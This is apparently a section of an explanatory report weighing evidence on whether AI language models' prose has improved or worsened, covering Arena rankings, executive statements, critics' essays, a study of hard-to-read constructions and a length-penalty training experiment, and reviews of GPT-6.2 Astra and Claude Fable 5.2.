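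In blind comparisons for Hemingway-bench, professional writers have also put newer models at the top. EQ-Bench's switch to harder prompts is weaker evidence of progress, because some model judges give perfect scores to machine-written stories that readers find ordinary.

The 80% figure is also indirect. Arena rarely shows voters a model from 2023 next to one from 2026, so the gap comes from a chain of comparisons between models of similar age. If voters favoured each new model by 20 points only because its phrases were fresh, and Arena stopped showing it before the freshness wore off, each model would beat the one before it about 53% of the time. After five replacements, the newest would be 100 points ahead of the first, which implies a 64% win rate, even though the writing had not improved. Nobody has measured this effect, and at this size it would explain less than half of the 238 points.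 Arena could check for it by putting old models back into its comparisons for a few weeks.

### The case for decline

In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said an unreleased model was "really good" at creative writing and posted its 1,172-word story about AI and grief. The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing* reported mixed reactions. The novelist Jeanette Winterson found the story "beautiful and moving", but a critic at Gizmodo thought the model's writing "still sucks".

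Ten months later, at a town hall for developers on January 26, 2026, someone asked Altman about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He explained that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity it sometimes neglects one thing while working on another. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) says the complaints had been coming in for weeks.

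Altman's criticism is fairly good evidence that many users found GPT-5.2 worse, because company heads seldom criticise a product they are still selling. It also fits the creative-writing ranking, where the earlier GPT-5 did much worse against its rivals than it did overall. But Altman gave no measurements and was talking about one model. On March 3, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 as ChatGPT's default with GPT-5.3 Instant, which it said was better at stories and articles, as AI Apps for Authors reported. The setback may have lasted only a few months, since by July GPT-5.3 was first on the French government's preference arena when style control was on.

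#### Jasmine Sun's three reasons

In a March 2026 essay in *The Atlantic*, the journalist Jasmine Sun asked why language models are so poor at literary language. Sun (2026), in *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, summarizes the essay in three reasons: good writing is hard to evaluate and therefore hard to train for, AI companies have other priorities, and good writing draws on a life that a model hasn't had.

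Sun thinks the first obstacle is the easiest to remove, because companies could hire better judges. One person who rated writing for Scale AI described having to count exclamation marks to assess tone and grade fan fiction for "factuality". Sun cites the 2023 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues to show that experts can do better, and says both the experts and the language models applying its tests reached a high level of consensus. This overstates the result, since the models' verdicts didn't match the experts'. The later experiment by Motwani and colleagues, in which readers preferred the stories of a model trained with a rubric, supports Sun's point better.

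Altman's explanation of GPT-5.2 supports the second reason. The third reason is harder to test, but it suggests that models should struggle most with reportage and memoir, which require the writer to have seen something. It also explains why Sun rates models more highly as editors, since an editor can work from what the writer has seen. Sun gave Claude a personal rubric and found Claude's comments as good as those of many human editors.

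Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* notes that the novelist and neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the writer Sam Kriss also concluded, separately, that language models write badly. Agreement among three such different writers is some evidence that the prose is bad now, but it doesn't show whether the prose has improved, because a critic can find the prose of 2026 lifeless and still think it better than the prose of 2023.

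#### Y Combinator's claim

Jared Friedman makes a stronger claim in the Winter 2027 edition of *Requests for Startups*, published by Y Combinator, which invests in young technology companies. He writes that models have got worse at writing as they have got better at code and mathematics, and that they sound "more robotic than the models from 2024 and 2025". He calls the problem structural because the reward signals that make a model good at code "actively flatten voice and style", and because the big laboratories will always put coding first. He then invites founders to build a model that people like talking to.

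This claim is an advertisement for a gap in the market, and it cites no measurements. Fogarty (2026), in *Is AI getting worse at writing?*, reports it along with one comparison of versions by the company Parse, which gave four versions of ChatGPT the same 1,500 prompts and found "I'd" in many more of the newer versions' answers. This shows that ChatGPT's manner has changed. Some readers, including Fogarty, dislike chatbots that talk about themselves, but others may find them friendlier.

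Friedman combines two explanations that predict different things. If writing suffers because companies neglect it, a company that makes the effort can train a model to write both code and prose well. Altman seems to believe this, since he has said that even coding models should write well. If training on code makes prose flat, every gain in coding should make the model's style somewhat worse, however hard the company tries.

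The evidence so far favours neglect over the structural view that training models to code makes their writing worse. Training the Olmo base model on code alone barely changed the variety of its stories. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 are strong at coding and still rank near the top for creative writing on Arena. They might write even better without the coding training, though, and no ranking can rule that out.

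### Sentences that are harder to read

The most detailed study of the complaint is *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* by Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026). They counted constructions that earlier experiments have linked to slower or more difficult reading. Nine of their 14 models were recent and large: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small versions of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3.

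The models wrote in three settings. In 120 casual conversations, another language model played the user for up to 12 turns. In 45 coding sessions, the large models looked for bugs in real software and explained their fixes. All 14 models also wrote school essays, for a total of 980.

| Construction | Example from a model | Large models compared with human text |
|---|---|---|
| Human action with a non-human subject | "A song doesn't ask you to turn melancholy into a calendar item" | More in all nine |
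| Rare word pairs | "verified red against the original" | More in all nine |
| Related words far apart | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | More in most, in conversation |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | More in most, in conversation |
| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | More in most, in conversation |

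They also counted nouns turned into verbs, as in "calendar it".

The human texts were film and television subtitles for the conversations, posts from a question-and-answer site for the coding sessions, and 2,934 highly rated essays by American school students. None is an ideal match. Subtitles are short lines of dialogue, while a chatbot often gives advice in paragraphs. The first two rows of the table rely only on the school essays, because Clark and colleagues have no human figures for those features in conversation or coding. A professional essayist might use more rare word pairs than a 15-year-old.

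In a second comparison, which doesn't need human writers, Clark and colleagues had a program translate each sentence into Japanese and back into English. This keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. If the model wrote "the job you hate" and the sentence came back as "the job that you hate", the model had picked the shorter of two available forms. After translation, most of the difficult features became rarer in the large models' conversations and coding replies, and relative clauses with "that" became more common.

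Machine translation pushes any text towards common wording and would probably remove some rare word pairs from good human prose too, so the method is more useful for comparing models with one another. The effects were small for the Llama models and the Olmo base model. They were larger for the Olmo assistant and larger again for the Olmo reasoning model, where they matched those of the leading models. All three Olmo models are the same size, so the later training seems to be responsible. This fits the earlier finding by Karouzos and colleagues that the Olmo reasoning model's stories became more varied in wording as their content became more alike.

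Newer models do not always write harder prose. Claude Opus 5.5 had lower figures than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the confidence intervals did not overlap. One pair of models can't establish a trend, but it shows that a developer can reverse the pattern in a single release.

A large gap in the study is that Clark and colleagues didn't test the texts on readers, so they have no measure of reading time or comprehension. They infer difficulty from experiments on the individual constructions, which context can make easy. For example, few people would struggle to understand "calendar it" in a chat about appointments. A direct test would give one group the original answers and another group plainer versions with the same content, then compare reading times and quiz scores.

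#### A penalty for length

Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is training in which a program checks the answer and no person has to understand it. If long answers also cost something, the model gains by leaving out words that help a reader. To see whether this could happen, they trained a small Qwen model to turn lists of facts into sentences, with this reward:

reward = (1 if the sentence is correct and well formed, otherwise 0) − λ × number of tokens

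Many sentences had two correct versions, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". Some runs also included the usual penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. In those runs the best possible solution satisfies

log-odds of the short version = original log-odds + λΔ/β

where Δ is the number of tokens saved. Suppose the original model uses each version half the time, the short one saves a single token, and β is 0.04. With λ = 0.01 the short version's share rises to 56%, and with λ = 0.1 it rises to 92%. A penalty that looks trivial for one word can therefore nearly eliminate the longer form.

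When the researchers left out the β penalty, the model dropped "that" more than 98% of the time at every positive value of λ, whereas people tend to keep it when what follows is hard to predict. The model also dropped "that" in similar phrases that weren't in the training, such as "sure (that)" and "so (that)". Of four less similar constructions, only one changed, and only without the β penalty, with "the old house's roof" replacing "the roof of the old house".

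The experiment makes the explanation plausible for small words like "that". It doesn't show that a length penalty produces strings of nouns or talking songs, or that leading companies train this way. It also only partly supports Y Combinator, because the pressure came from the length penalty and the model never saw any code. If the penalty is the problem, a company could reduce it for words that readers need.

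### GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

OpenAI released two flagship models in the autumn of 2026, and one group of reviewers reached opposite verdicts on them. In September, OpenAI promised in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model would write clear documents that match the user's writing style. In *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*, the staff of Every, which reviews AI models in its newsletter, said Astra had given them writing they wanted to keep.

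GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its documents "read less like AI" and its writing is more direct and specific, with less filler. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi's collection of mostly negative reactions, quotes Every as calling the model "a real step back for writing". But one programmer thought it was "much stronger at writing clearly" than the leading Claude models, and another user called its thoughts readable. Altman said that OpenAI still had work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

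Both sides could be right about different texts. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the model is more concise by default than earlier ones, but that after a long task it can leave abbreviations, jargon and shorthand from its reasoning in the final answer. OpenAI suggests telling it to write for someone who hasn't followed the work. The concise style may improve a two-page memo, while a report written after six hours of coding may be unreadable to the person who asked for it. The compression account would predict this, and OpenAI promotes the new models partly for using fewer tokens.

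OpenAI doesn't present its largest model as the obvious choice for prose either. Its developer guide recommends the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra for "clear, natural writing".

In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi quotes Anthropic as saying that testers found Claude Fable 5.2 communicates more clearly than earlier Fable models. The statement includes no figures, so the model's narrow lead in Arena's creative-writing ranking is better evidence.

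Anthropic has acknowledged a fault in the previous version's prose. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Shares Power Prompts That Improve AI Results* describes the company's advice to users of Fable 5.1 on "mannered prose", which uses metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do. Examples are "a dial worth turning" for "a parameter worth varying" and "this point earns its keep" for "this point still matters". The second example gives a human action to a non-human subject, a construction that Clark and colleagues found in all nine large models. Anthropic says that even the short instruction "Please remove all mannered prose" can work. If so, the model can write plainly, but its training has made mannered prose a habit.

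### Tired readers

The OpenAI employee known as roon and the AI policy writer Dean Ball offer a third explanation, that the prose is no worse but readers are tired of the same mannerisms.

Complaints could grow even as the writing improves. Suppose that in 2024 someone read ten machine-written texts a week, and 30% of them used the pattern "not X, but Y". If in 2026 the same person reads 200 a week and only 10% use it, they meet the pattern in 20 texts a week instead of three. Exposure has grown. Hindustan Times' *AI often makes writing worse. (Even if it makes it better)* cites an estimate by Pangram, which makes an AI-text detector, that 41% of longer LinkedIn posts use AI.

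*Why Is AI Bad at Writing?* (Wang, 2026) describes a heavy user's experience with recent Claude models, which use "load-bearing" so often that the phrase has become a joke and end point after point with a short, dramatic sentence. One such sentence can close an argument well, but when every paragraph has one, none stands out. Wang expects developers to remove each habit once enough people notice it, and new ones to appear with the next model.

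One reply is that constant repetition is itself bad writing. An editor would object to a columnist who used "load-bearing" every week, and a model that reuses its phrases and plots has a real fault, related to the loss of variety that training causes. This is fair, but it is about a thousand texts by one author, and the original question was whether a single text is worse. Someone who receives one letter written by Claude has no reason to mind a phrase they have never seen before.

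Boredom with a familiar style also can't easily explain why people complain about some models and not others. The users who complained about GPT-5.2 said the older GPT-4.5 was better. If boredom were the whole problem, the older model's habits should have bothered them more, unless they had hardly used it. Every's reviewers liked GPT-6 Astra in September and disliked its successor's writing ten weeks later, which is a short time to get bored of a style. But the reviewers knew which model they were reading, and a disappointing performance on other tasks may have affected their view of its prose.

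The essay in the Hindustan Times gives another reason people dislike AI prose. It argues that the prose is often better than human prose, but that people resent it where they expect a person to have made an effort. Few readers care if a company uses AI to announce a parking policy. But if the policy causes trouble and the company uses AI to apologise, readers may feel moral disgust, according to the marketing researcher Colleen Kirk. More complaints could therefore mean that people are using models for more personal kinds of writing.

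Researchers could distinguish between the main explanations with one experiment. They would give the same prompts to a 2024 model and a current one, then show the answers, without the models' names, to people who rarely use AI and people who use it every day.

| If this is true | People who rarely use AI | People who use AI every day |
|---|---|---|
| The writing has improved | Prefer the new model | Prefer the new model |
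| The writing has got worse | Prefer the old model | Prefer the old model |
| Readers are tired of it | Don't prefer the old model | Prefer whichever model's habits they have met less often |

The third row would be clearest if the daily users also chose well-written human text more often than the others did. None of the studies above makes this comparison.

### Fiction, office documents and chat

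The evidence of improvement is strongest for short fiction. In 2023, experts rated professional authors' stories far above the models', whereas ordinary readers in the 2026 Villanova study rated ChatGPT's stories slightly above published ones. The judges and methods differed, so these results don't measure a rate of progress. Together with the creative-writing votes, though, they make it very likely that model fiction has improved since 2023. Whether it has improved since early 2025 is less certain, because the blinded studies don't compare successive models. The October 2026 study of difficult sentences provides almost no evidence on this question, because only one of its ten conversation topics was a story and some of the constructions it counts, such as giving human actions to things, are ordinary literary devices.

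A writer of long fiction has to remember what has already happened. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of retrieving particular items from texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A 100,000-word novel has roughly 130,000 tokens, so the model can search several novels' worth of text with few mistakes. A model that can find the chapter in which a character lost an eye is less likely to give the character two eyes later. But the model has to check without being prompted, whereas the test specifies what to find. Sudowrite, which sells AI tools to novelists, says in *New AI Model* (2026) that Astra may keep better continuity across chapters and sounds "a bit more human" than earlier GPT models. It adds that it still has a lot to learn about how the model handles long fiction.

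The quality of models' office documents seems to go up and down from one release to the next, depending on what the developer worked on. OpenAI itself said GPT-5.2 was a step backwards, and reviewers disagree about GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 uses fewer difficult constructions than Opus 5. A business that relies on a model for its letters therefore has reason to try a new version before switching.

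Y Combinator's complaint applies to chat, since Friedman wants a model that people like talking to. Arena's voters prefer the newer models' answers, but they often vote after a single exchange and may be rewarding accuracy as much as voice. Clark and colleagues found smaller effects in single essays than in long conversations and coding sessions, and they suggest that some patterns emerge over many turns. If they are right, people who use models all day see more of the worst prose than Arena's voters do. A fair test of whether chat has become more robotic would compare a 2024 model with a current one at both the first and twelfth turns of a conversation.
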